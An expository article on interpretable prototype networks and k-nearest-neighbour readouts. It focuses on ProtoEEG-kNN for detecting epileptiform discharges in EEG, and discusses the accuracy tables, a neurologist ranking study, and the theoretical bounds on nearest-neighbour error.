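# Replacing learned prototypes with nearest training examples: accuracy and interpretability of k-nearest-neighbour readouts

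## Prototype networks and the nearest-neighbour rule

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by its similarity to a small set of stored reference points called prototypes. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier uses the training examples themselves as reference points. It finds the k examples most similar to the input and predicts from their labels. Both methods can show a person the cases behind a prediction, so both appear in research on interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose workings people can follow. The two are similar enough in structure that one can train a network with prototypes and then replace the prototypes with a nearest-neighbour search.

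A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and outputs one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because moving a 7 two pixels to the left changes many of these numbers, even though the digit is still a 7. The first part of the network, the *encoder*, therefore turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, say 40. This list is the image's *embedding*, and it serves as the coordinates of a point in a 40-dimensional space. The last step, the *readout*, turns the embedding into a prediction.

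In most classifiers the readout is a *linear head*. For each class c it holds one trained weight per coordinate of the embedding z, and it adds up the weighted coordinates:

$$\text{score}_c = w_{c,1}z_1 + w_{c,2}z_2 + \dots + w_{c,40}z_{40}$$

A linear head computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the encoder's output coordinates, often with a constant added. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities. A linear head trained on top of a *frozen* encoder, meaning one that is not trained any further, is called a *linear probe*. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but nobody can say what a given coordinate stands for, so a complete list of coordinates and weights is accurate but doesn't help a reader understand the prediction.

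### Prototypes of whole images

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, gave the linear head inputs that a person can look at. Their digit network stores 15 prototypes, each of them a point in the same 40-dimensional space as the embeddings, and it classifies an image x in three steps:

1. The encoder computes the embedding z = f(x).
2. The *prototype layer* computes the squared distance from z to each prototype, $\|z - p_j\|^2$.
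3. A linear head takes a weighted sum of the 15 distances for each class, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

The head receives distances, where a large number means a poor match, so the most important weights are negative. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, so an image far from that prototype is very unlikely to be classified as a 0. A simpler version has one prototype per class and a fixed weight of −1 between each prototype and its own class, so it predicts the class of the nearest prototype.

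A prototype is a list of 40 numbers, so showing it takes an extra device. The network of Li and colleagues includes a decoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an image from its embedding, and the decoder can draw a prototype too. Good drawings need help from the training objective. Alongside the classification error and the reconstruction error it has two terms:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2$$

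Here m is the number of prototypes and n is the number of training images. A small $R_1$ means that every prototype lies close to some training image, and a small $R_2$ means that every training image lies close to some prototype. When the researchers removed both terms in an experiment on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes were near-copies of each other and the prototypes no longer covered the data.

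Using prototypes barely reduced accuracy. The digit network scored 99.22% on the test set, against 99.24% for a version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes and 99.23% for a plain convolutional network (the standard type for images). On the car pictures, the network with prototypes scored 93.5%, against 94.2% without them, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. Both datasets are easy, so these results are weak evidence about accuracy on harder ones.

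One of the 15 prototypes shows why an explanation should include the weights. It looks like a 2 when decoded, but its weight for class 2 is −2.69, while its weights for 7 and 8 are −4.82 and −4.14. Li and colleagues reasonably explain that the 2 would resemble a 7 if its tail were hidden and an 8 if its ends were joined. Still, a person who saw only the picture would be unlikely to guess that distance from this prototype lowers the score for 7 more than the score for 2.

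### Prototypes of image parts

A bird's head may resemble one earlier photograph and its wing another, and a single comparison of whole images does not separate these resemblances. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, therefore built a network that compares parts of images, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), and tested it on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Most later prototype networks descend from ProtoPNet.

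ProtoPNet's encoder outputs a grid of 7 by 7 vectors for each photograph, one vector for each region, or patch. A prototype is a single vector of the same length as one grid cell. There are ten per species, 2,000 in all. The prototype layer measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 patches, converts it to a similarity, and keeps the best match:

$$s_j = \max_{\text{patches}} \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

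with ε a small constant. The value is large when some patch lies almost on top of the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A linear head then adds up the weighted similarities. For one test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a head prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.499 and its wing matched a wing prototype with 4.392, and both went into the woodpecker score.

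Training runs in three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes change together while the head stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to all others. The objective adds two terms to the classification error. With $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes that belong to the species of training image i, they are:

$$\text{Cluster} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \|z - p_j\|^2$$

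$$\text{Separation} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \|z - p_j\|^2$$

For each training image, the cluster loss is the smallest distance between any of the image's patches and any prototype of its own species, so lowering the loss pulls that patch and prototype together. The separation loss is the negative of the smallest distance to any prototype of *another* species, so lowering it pushes them apart. Training therefore groups embeddings by class, which a nearest-neighbour search also needs.

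The second stage is projection. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch embedding among the training images of its own species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z} \|z - p_j\|, \quad z \in \text{patches of training images of the same species}$$

From then on, the prototype is the embedding of a piece of a real photograph, so one can show that piece without a decoder. This helps because Chen and colleagues report that the earlier design's decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

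Moving the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a simplified head and small enough moves, a correct prediction stays correct if its score leads the runner-up by at least 2m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. This bound is loose, since with ten prototypes per class the required lead is always above 13.8, however little the prototypes move. In practice, the third stage partly corrects for these changes by retraining the head alone, with a penalty that drives the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero, so that a species' score depends mainly on resemblances to that species.

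ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points higher than that of the same encoder with an ordinary readout (78.0% against 75.1%, with the VGG-19 encoder) to 3.5 points lower (78.0% against 81.5%, with ResNet-152). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%.

Later designs follow the same plan with different components. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, list several that replace Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and they cite a finding that this change is the main reason recent prototype networks reach top accuracy. Learned prototypes have known weaknesses. Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes represent background, and its developers offer a pruning step to remove them. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes left without constraints drift towards the single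 most informative region of the object, so several may cover the same part. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, also point to criticism of how ProtoPNet chooses the rectangle of pixels it displays for a prototype.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Both networks were designed as an alternative to *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate procedure explains a prediction after it has been made. A common example is a saliency map, which colours the pixels identified as important to the prediction. Li and colleagues object that one can often construct several convincing but conflicting explanations of the same prediction, none of them the actual reason for it. A prototype network displays the similarities it used to compute the score, so its explanation is called *faithful*, meaning that it states what determined the prediction.

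Some prototype methods don't use their prototypes to make predictions. *OPAL* (2026) mentions two recent methods that extract prototypes from an already trained classifier without changing its predictions. Those prototypes are post-hoc explanations, even if the resulting pictures resemble ProtoPNet's.

A built-in explanation can also be incomplete. ProtoPNet's score depends on 2,000 similarities, but the usual display shows about ten. Soria and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many prototypes one must list to guarantee the prediction. One algorithm they describe adds prototypes in order of similarity until no possible values for the remaining prototypes could change the predicted class. The encoder also stays opaque. The network's arithmetic explains how a small distance between two patches raised the woodpecker score, but not why the encoder put those patches close together.

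### The nearest-neighbour rule

The kNN rule is far older than any of these networks; *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, traces it to work by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and by Cover and Hart in 1967. Applied to embeddings, it needs a *case bank*, the stored embeddings $z_i$ and labels $y_i$ of all training examples. For a new input with embedding z, one computes its similarity to every stored embedding, commonly the cosine similarity:

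$$\cos(z, z_i) = \frac{z \cdot z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|}$$

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1 the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(z, z_i), so both measures pick the same neighbours; they can disagree only when lengths vary. Let $N_k$ be the k examples with the highest similarity. The prediction is then either a majority vote or an average of labels:

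$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in N_k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k} y_i$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if neighbour i has label c and 0 otherwise. Suppose k is 5 and the neighbours of a smudged digit have the labels 9, 9, 4, 9 and 4. The vote gives 9. Averaging $\mathbf{1}[y_i = 9]$ over the neighbours gives 0.6, which can be read as a rough probability that the digit is a 9. Averages also suit labels that are already fractions, such as those for the brain recordings in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025), which come from the votes of eight physicians. A readout that votes or averages in this way is called a *kNN readout*. It has no weights to train, but someone has to choose k.

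Running the rule on learned embeddings also predates prototype networks of the kind above. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, trained an encoder for this purpose. Each training image is randomly assigned another as its neighbour, with a probability that falls off exponentially with the squared distance between their embeddings, and training maximises the expected number of images whose neighbour is of the same class. On the same digit collection, with embeddings of 30 numbers, they got error rates between 1.00% and 1.08% for k from 1 to 7. The best rates they cite for other general methods were 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.6% for a neural network with standard training. They aimed for accuracy and did not consider interpretability.

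*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) takes a trained network and, at every layer, finds the k = 75 training examples whose vectors are nearest to the input's. For each candidate label, it counts how many neighbours across all layers have a different label. It then compares that count with the counts for a few hundred held-out examples and predicts the label with the best support. Accuracy barely changed: 99.1% against the original network's 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel present the neighbours as explanations that people can readily understand, an idea they credit to earlier work by Caruana and colleagues.

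Papernot and McDaniel's best-known illustration is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard image classifier labelled "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When the football was cropped out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players on grass. They reasonably conjecture that the ball, and perhaps not only skin colour, contributed to the error. This explanation is post-hoc by the distinction above, because the classifier's ordinary readout made the prediction and the search looked for neighbours only within the predicted class.

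A nearest-neighbour search is part of the model's computation if the neighbours' labels determine the output. If a linear head determines the output and the search only finds training images with similar embeddings, the neighbours are illustrations. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, use the term "twin systems" for the second arrangement. They note that the search may return an example for which the model predicts a different class than it does for the input, which is likely to confuse the person who asked for an explanation. In a kNN readout, a neighbour with a different label counts as a vote for that label.

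*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives two reasons for using prototypes instead of the whole training set. Searching the whole set takes many distance computations, and the nearest examples may be poor representatives of their class, which makes reasoning from them hard to follow. A short list of well-chosen prototypes avoids both problems, but it has to represent all the training data. Li and colleagues, for example, used 15 prototypes for a network trained on 55,000 digits. What would be gained and lost if every training example became a prototype?

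## How the prototype layer is replaced by the training set

Tang and colleagues used every training example as a prototype in ProtoEEG-kNN, a network for detecting signs of epilepsy in recordings of brain activity. They first trained a prototype network, much as Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, then replaced its prototypes and linear head with a nearest-neighbour search. They evaluated the network before and after the replacement, which makes this an unusually direct comparison of the two readouts.

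### One-second recordings with eight opinions each

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Between seizures, people with epilepsy often have brief abnormal bursts in this signal, called interictal epileptiform discharges. Neurologists look for these discharges when they diagnose epilepsy. The discharges are hard to identify because they vary widely in shape and location on the head, and because harmless waves can look much the same.

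The dataset has 16,499 one-second recordings. Each recording has 37 channels with 128 measurements per channel, or 4,736 numbers in all. A channel is a single voltage trace, such as one electrode measured against the average of the others. Eight specialist physicians independently marked whether they saw a discharge, and they disagreed on 80.68% of the recordings. Tang and colleagues therefore used the fraction of physicians who voted yes as the label, which ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8. A majority label would treat five votes and eight votes the same, even though three physicians saw no discharge in the first case.

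The training set has 12,411 recordings, the validation set 2,151 and the test set 1,937, and no patient appears in more than one set. This separation matters for any classifier, but especially for a kNN readout. Without it, the nearest neighbour of a test recording would often be another second of recording from the same patient, and the readout could score well by recognising patients.

Tang, Willard and colleagues (2023) had already built a prototype network for this task, *ProtoEEGNet*. They treated the nine possible vote counts as nine classes and trained 12 prototypes for each, 108 in all, each representing a whole recording. Their network did about as well as SpikeNet, an earlier discharge detector with an ordinary readout, whose encoder they reused. They dismissed existing nearest-neighbour methods for this task as slower or less accurate than black boxes. They also acknowledged that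 it was difficult to ensure that each recording had at least one prototype that represented it well. Two years later, several of the same researchers adopted a nearest-neighbour method to address this problem.

### Stage one: prototypes shape the embedding

The encoder of ProtoEEG-kNN is again SpikeNet without its last step, but modified to process each channel separately. An embedding is now a set of 37 vectors, one per channel, and a prototype has the same form. The 2023 network mixed all the channels into a single vector, so nobody could see which part of the head a match depended on.

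The similarity between a recording x and a prototype p starts with four comparisons in each channel c:

$$s^{\text{emb}}_c = \frac{f_c(x)\cdot p_c}{\|f_c(x)\|\,\|p_c\|} \qquad s^{\text{range}}_c = 1 - \frac{|R(x_c) - p^{\text{range}}_c|}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$$s^{\text{var}}_c = 1 - \frac{|V(x_c) - p^{\text{var}}_c|}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}} \qquad s^{\text{freq}}_c = \frac{a}{\big\|\,|F(x_c)| - |p^{\text{freq}}_c|\,\big\| + \epsilon}$$

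The first is the cosine similarity of the two embedding vectors. The other three use quantities that can be computed without a neural network. R is the range, the highest voltage minus the lowest. V is the variance, which measures how widely the voltages scatter around their mean. F is the Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency in the signal. The maxima and minima come from the whole training set. The constants a and ε are small, and the range and variance formulas also have an ε in the denominator to avoid division by zero.

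Tang and colleagues explained why they chose these three statistics in their public reply to the conference's reviewers. Range helps match waves of similar height, variance separates erratic activity from a flat background, and the frequency spectrum helps match signals of similar sharpness and rhythm. All three also change little when the same spike comes earlier or later in the second.

A weighted sum combines the four comparisons within each channel, and a second weighted sum combines the channels:

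$$s_c = \lambda_1 s^{\text{emb}}_c + \lambda_2 s^{\text{range}}_c + \lambda_3 s^{\text{var}}_c + \lambda_4 s^{\text{freq}}_c, \qquad \text{sim}(x,p) = \sum_{c=1}^{37} w_c(x)\, s_c$$

The four λ values are learned in training, are positive and add up to 1. The channel weights w come from masking. To find the weight of channel c, one sets every other channel to zero, runs SpikeNet with its original classifier, and divides the resulting score by the sum of the scores for all 37 channels. A channel therefore gets a large weight if SpikeNet detects a discharge from that channel alone. In an example that Tang and colleagues illustrate, one channel has a combined similarity of 0.97 and a weight of 0.14, about five times the average of 1/37. Another channel matches slightly better, at 0.99, but its weight is 0.02, so it barely affects the total.

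Because of the masking procedure, SpikeNet's trained classifier still affects which stored recordings count as similar, even though replacing the prototypes with training examples removes the prototype network's own head. The model is therefore still partly a black box, since a physician can see which channels got the most weight but not why SpikeNet scored them highly.

During this first stage a linear head turns the similarities to the M prototypes into a single number ŷ between 0 and 1, the predicted fraction of yes votes. The main term in the training objective is the binary cross-entropy:

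$$-y\log\hat{y} - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})$$

For a fractional label y, this is smallest when ŷ equals y. If five of the eight physicians saw a discharge, the ideal output is 0.625, and an output near 1 costs more. Tang and colleagues also adapted ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms to the votes:

$$\text{Cluster} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i y_i \max_{j:\,c_j = y_i} \text{sim}(x_i, p_j) \qquad \text{Separation} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i |c_{j^*} - y_i|\;\text{sim}(x_i, p_{j^*})$$

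B is the number of recordings in a training batch, $c_j$ is the vote fraction that prototype j represents, and j* is the most similar prototype with a different vote fraction from the recording's. The cluster term pulls a recording with eight votes towards a prototype with the same vote fraction at full strength, a recording with one vote at an eighth of that strength, and a recording with no votes not at all. Tang and colleagues say this is intentional, because matching discharges matters more to them than matching their absence. The separation term penalises an eight-vote recording eight times as much for resembling a zero-vote prototype as for resembling a seven-vote prototype equally closely. The loss therefore favours embeddings arranged roughly in order of votes, which should benefit a readout that averages the votes of nearby recordings.

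The objective also has two smaller terms. One penalises prototypes that point in similar directions, and the other keeps the embedding comparison from outweighing range, variance and frequency. Training the whole network took about five hours on one GPU.

### Stage two: the exchange

The second stage involves no further training of the network. It works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on all 12,411 training recordings. Store each embedding together with the recording's range, variance, frequency spectrum and label. This is the case bank.
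2. For a new recording, compute its similarity to every stored recording, using the same formula as before.
3. Take the ten most similar recordings and output the mean of their labels.

Suppose the ten neighbours of a new recording got 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 4 votes. That makes 69 of a possible 80, so the output is 0.86, which is a yes at a threshold of 0.5. Tang and colleagues tried k = 5, 10, 15 and 20, and 10 gave the highest accuracy on the validation set.

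Tang and colleagues had kept ProtoPNet's projection step, so the prototypes they discarded already corresponded to training recordings. Replacing the prototypes with the training set increases the number of recordings used for comparison from M to all N. If the new network had as many prototypes as its 2023 predecessor, the number of comparisons rose about 115-fold. The time to process the whole test set rose only from about two seconds to about six.

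Replacing the prototypes with training recordings also changes how similarities affect the output. The linear head added up weighted similarities to all the prototypes, whereas the kNN readout uses similarity only to select the ten nearest recordings, which then count equally. Tang and colleagues made both changes at once, so one can't tell how much of any improvement comes from having more reference points and how much from dropping the trained weights. They could have separated the two by averaging the labels of the nearest few among the original M prototypes, or by training a linear head on the similarities to all N recordings, but they report neither experiment.

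### Accuracy before and after

Tang and colleagues used three measures, which respond to quite different kinds of error.

*Accuracy* is the share of test recordings that the model puts on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold, where four or more votes count as a discharge. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with a discharge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave AUROC as it was. *R²* compares the output with the actual fraction of votes:

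$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here ȳ is the mean label. A model that always predicts ȳ scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and a model can score below 0 if its errors are large enough.

Tang and colleagues call the network EEG-ProtoPNet before training examples replace its prototypes. The comparison includes SpikeNet and two nearest-neighbour searches that use no learned embedding, one on the frequency spectrum and one on range, variance and spectrum together. It also includes the method from *Deep kNN for Medical Image Classification* (Zhuang, Cai and colleagues, 2020), which trains an encoder directly for nearest-neighbour classification, without prototypes. This method is different from Papernot and McDaniel's similarly named Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

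| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN on frequency spectrum | 70.72 | 0.720 | 0.209 |
| kNN on range, variance and spectrum | 74.39 | 0.733 | 0.210 |
| SpikeNet | 77.12 | 0.844 | 0.429 |
| Deep kNN | 77.16 | 0.805 | 0.341 |
| EEG-ProtoPNet (before the exchange) | 80.24 | 0.866 | 0.207 |
| ProtoEEG-kNN (after the exchange) | 81.15 | 0.876 | 0.529 |
| kNN on the learned embedding alone | 81.09 | 0.885 | 0.531 |

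Replacing the prototypes with training examples raised accuracy by 0.91 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,937 test recordings. Across three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.36 points for the prototype network and 0.29 for ProtoEEG-kNN. AUROC rose by 0.010, with standard deviations of 0.006 and less than 0.001 respectively. One reviewer complained that the significance of such differences is hard to judge from a single train-test split, which seems right. The results suggest that the replacement did not reduce accuracy or AUROC and may have improved them slightly.

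R² is another matter. It went from 0.207 to 0.529, far more than the variation between training runs can explain.

The prototype network orders recordings better than SpikeNet does, yet its R² of 0.207 is less than half of SpikeNet's and no better than that of a search on raw frequency spectra. A network can order recordings well and still have a poor R² if its outputs are systematically too extreme, too high or too low. For example, if four recordings have labels of 0.25, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.75, and a model outputs 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, its accuracy is 100% and its AUROC is 1. But its R² is −0.48, which means it predicts the votes less well than a constant output of 0.5 would.

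There are at least two plausible reasons why the linear head had this problem and the kNN readout didn't. First, the head can produce any value between 0 and 1, including values much more extreme than any nearby vote count, whereas an average of ten labels always lies between the lowest and highest label. Second, the training procedure may also have distorted the head. Tang and colleagues used class-balanced sampling, which shows the network rare classes more often than they occur in the data, and a head trained this way can easily misestimate how common discharges are. The case bank holds each training recording once, in the original proportions.

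If this is what happened, there are simpler remedies than a nearest-neighbour search. One is recalibration, which uses the validation recordings to fit a rising curve that converts the head's outputs into vote fractions. This can raise R² a great deal without changing AUROC, because a rising curve preserves order. Another is to train a fresh linear head on the frozen embedding with the data in their original proportions. Tang and colleagues tested neither, so their result shows that the kNN readout predicts vote fractions much better than this head did, but not whether it would beat a well-calibrated one. The small change in AUROC suggests that the two readouts order recordings almost equally well, so recalibration would probably close a good part of the gap in R².

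The other rows support the first stage more than the second. Nearest-neighbour searches without a learned embedding were the least accurate, at 7 to 10 points below ProtoEEG-kNN, so a large set of examples is not enough. Deep kNN had a learned embedding and was still 4 points behind, which could mean that prototypes are a good way to train an encoder even if they are later discarded. However, this comparison wasn't quite even, because Tang and colleagues ran an automated search for the best settings of their own model but trained Deep kNN with settings copied from Zhuang and colleagues' work on medical images.

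One reviewer asked why the table has no row for the 2023 network. Tang and colleagues answered that the network came from a short workshop abstract without public code. They instead compared the two models indirectly, by their improvement over SpikeNet's AUROC, which was 0.7% for the 2023 network and 3.7% for ProtoEEG-kNN, though the two used different data splits.

### The interpretable additions don't improve accuracy

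The last row of the table is an ablation, a version of the model with parts removed to test what they contribute. It omits the channel weights and three statistics (range, variance and frequency), which leaves a plain kNN readout on the embedding. Its accuracy is practically the same as the full model's, and its AUROC is higher, at 0.885 against 0.876. Removing only the channel weights gave an accuracy of 80.74% and an AUROC of 0.878. Removing only the three statistics gave 80.91% and 0.878.

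The parts of the similarity formula that a neurologist can follow do not measurably improve the predictions and may make them slightly worse. Tang and colleagues accept this and regard it as good news, because they added these parts to find neighbours that look more like the input without losing accuracy. That goal is reasonable, but the additions are then justified only if they produce better matches, and the evidence for this is thin. They show examples in which the full model's neighbours resemble the input more closely than those of the stripped-down versions, but they left the stripped-down versions out when they asked physicians to judge matches.

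A reviewer also objected that the researchers ran the ablations on the test set, which can lead people to choose whichever design happens to score best there. The objection is methodologically correct, but the risk looks small here because anyone choosing by test-set AUROC or R² would have picked one of the simpler versions.

### Physicians rank the matches

Four board-certified neurologists with 2 to 16 years of practice and one neurology fellow took part in the study of match quality. For each of 100 reference recordings from the test set, they ranked four candidates by similarity to the reference, without knowing where the candidates came from. Three candidates were the top matches from ProtoEEG-kNN, Deep kNN and EEG-ProtoPNet. The fourth was a random recording with the same label as the reference.

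Tang and colleagues summarised the rankings with a Plackett–Luce model. It gives each method a positive weight and treats a ranking as a series of draws: the chance that a method comes first is its share of the total weight, the chance that another comes second is its share of the weight that remains, and so on. For four methods with weights w, the probability of the order A, B, C, D is:

$$\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C+w_D}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C+w_D}\cdot\frac{w_C}{w_C+w_D}$$

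| Source of the candidate | Plackett–Luce weight (95% interval) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 0.462 (0.427–0.501) | 47.4% |
| Deep kNN | 0.333 (0.298–0.368) | 37.0% |
| Random, same label | 0.128 (0.111–0.144) | 10.4% |
| EEG-ProtoPNet | 0.078 (0.065–0.088) | 5.2% |

The weights also give the probability that physicians would find one recording more similar than another. They would choose ProtoEEG-kNN's top match over Deep kNN's about 58% of the time, a real but modest lead. They would choose it over a random recording with the right label about 78% of the time, so the random recording would seem more similar in roughly one case in five.

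The most surprising result is that the prototype network came last. Its match would beat a random recording only about 38% of the time. The small number of prototypes can't fully explain this. Suppose the network had 12 prototypes per vote count, like its predecessor, which would give it 36 with at least six votes. If these were ordinary recordings and the network's similarity measure agreed with the physicians' judgments, the best of the 36 would look closer than a single random recording 36 times out of 37. The small set explains why the match is worse than the best of 12,411, but something else must have made it worse than a random recording.

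The physicians may have ranked the nearest prototype last because its label sometimes differed from the reference's. The random recording always had the same label as the reference, so by the physicians' own votes it showed a discharge. The nearest prototype didn't have to share that label, and could have come from a class in which few or no physicians had seen a discharge. Another possibility is that projection placed some prototypes on unusual recordings, because the training objective pushes prototypes away from each other. Such prototypes can still help a linear head tell the classes apart, whether or not they resemble other recordings. Tang and colleagues blame the extreme variability of discharges, which they say makes it hard to learn meaningful prototypes. They don't report how often the nearest prototype had the wrong label, which would be an easy test of the first explanation.

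Replacing the prototypes with the training set fixed the problem, whatever its cause. EEG-ProtoPNet and ProtoEEG-kNN have the same encoder and similarity formula, but the share of first places from the physicians rose from 5.2% to 47.4% when the search could draw on the entire training set. This is much better evidence for the replacement than the 0.91-point gain in accuracy. Deep kNN also searches the whole training set, and the physicians put its matches first seven times as often as the prototype network's, even though it classifies recordings less accurately. A large pool seems to matter more than an accurate classifier for finding a recording that looks similar.

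The study covers only the easiest kind of case. Every reference recording had a label of at least 0.75, meaning that at least six of the eight physicians had seen a discharge. Tang and colleagues chose these recordings so that there would be a clear pattern to match. The study did not test recordings that split the experts, where a physician would presumably want the most help. It also did not test recordings without discharges, and matches for those may be worse because the cluster term does not train the encoder to group recordings that got no votes. The physicians also judged only the single best match, although ten recordings determine each prediction.

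They ranked similarity but made no diagnoses. A neighbour can look very much like the input without helping a physician notice that the model is wrong, and it could even make a wrong prediction more convincing.

All of these results come from one dataset, and Tang and colleagues call for validation on other groups of patients. A reviewer worried that this kind of model in particular might need retraining for recordings made elsewhere, because it compares each new recording with its training set. Other equipment or a different mix of patients could shift the embeddings, and then even the nearest of the 12,411 stored recordings might be a poor match.

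## When a nearest-neighbour readout keeps accuracy

Tang and colleagues lost no accuracy when they discarded their prototypes, but they had trained their encoder in a way that suits nearest-neighbour search. Researchers train most encoders for other purposes. Switching from a linear head to kNN on these encoders lowers accuracy by anywhere from about one percentage point to almost thirty, depending on the encoder.

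### Two readouts of one embedding

A linear head can ignore a coordinate unrelated to the class by giving it a weight of zero. In plain kNN, a coordinate's effect on the distance depends only on how widely its values spread, so an irrelevant coordinate with a wide spread can determine which examples are nearest.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the class depends only on the sign of $x_2$. The query is (4, 1), so its correct class is "positive". The case bank holds a negative example at (4.1, −1) and a positive example at (7, 1). Their Euclidean distances from the query are:

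$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{3^2 + 0^2} = 3$$

The negative example is nearer, so a search with k = 1 gives the wrong answer. The positive example is farther away because it differs from the query by 3 in $x_1$, which is irrelevant to the class. A linear head with a weight of 0 on $x_1$ and 1 on $x_2$ classifies all three points correctly.

Now multiply $x_2$ by ten everywhere. The distance to the negative example grows to 20.0, the distance to the positive one is still 3, and kNN gets the answer right. The linear head gains nothing from the change, since a weight of 0.1 on the new coordinate gives exactly the scores it gave before. The same holds for any invertible matrix A that stretches or shears the embedding:

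$$w \cdot z = (A^{-\top} w) \cdot (A z)$$

Every linear head on the old embedding z therefore has an exact counterpart on the new embedding Az. The nearest neighbours have no such guarantee unless A only rotates or reflects the space or scales all of it equally. Two encoders can thus support equally good linear heads and very different kNN readouts. (In practice, penalties on large weights and limited training time make linear heads somewhat sensitive to scale too.)

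Cosine similarity happens to get the original case right, because the positive example at (7, 1) lies in almost the same direction as the query. Its similarity is 0.995, against 0.885 for the negative example. But if the positive example is at (2, 3) instead, its similarity is only 0.740, and the negative example becomes the nearest neighbour. Multiplying $x_2$ by ten corrects this error as well.

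A common remedy is to standardise the embedding by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives all coordinates the same spread, but it doesn't use the labels, so it can't identify which coordinates predict the label. In the Euclidean example, the two stored points have standard deviations of 1.45 in $x_1$ and 1 in $x_2$. After dividing by these, the distances are 2.00 and 2.07, so the wrong example is still nearest.

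kNN can also be the better readout. Suppose one class sits near 0 and near 10 on a line, and the other sits near 5. A linear head for two classes can only cut the line at one point, so it must get one of the three groups wrong. kNN handles all three easily, because it needs each query to have neighbours of its own class and doesn't need the class to lie on one side of a boundary.

### Cover and Hart's bound

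There is a classical theorem about how badly the nearest-neighbour rule can do. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the same embedding, known as the Bayes error. Let R be the error rate of the rule with k = 1 as the number of stored examples grows without limit. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that for M classes, under mild conditions:

$$R^* \le R \le R^*\left(2 - \frac{M}{M-1}R^*\right)$$

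A single-nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. With two classes, if the best possible classifier has an error of 5% (the Bayes error), the nearest-neighbour error can't exceed 9.5%.

With enough examples, the nearest neighbour lies at practically the same point as the query, so the two labels are independent draws with the same probabilities. If there are two classes and the less likely one has probability e at that point, the best classifier errs with probability e. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), at most 2e. Averaging over all queries gives the bound. If k also grows, but more slowly than the number of examples, the factor of two disappears and the error falls to R*.

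This guarantees very little when a nearest-neighbour readout replaces a linear head, because a factor of two is large. If a linear head with 83.4% accuracy were the best possible classifier of 1,000 classes, the bound would still allow a nearest-neighbour error of 30.4%, or an accuracy of under 70%. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many examples, where some stored point would lie almost exactly at (4, 1) and the scale of the irrelevant coordinate would not matter. The problem in the example comes entirely from having too few stored points, and the bound does not specify how many would be enough.

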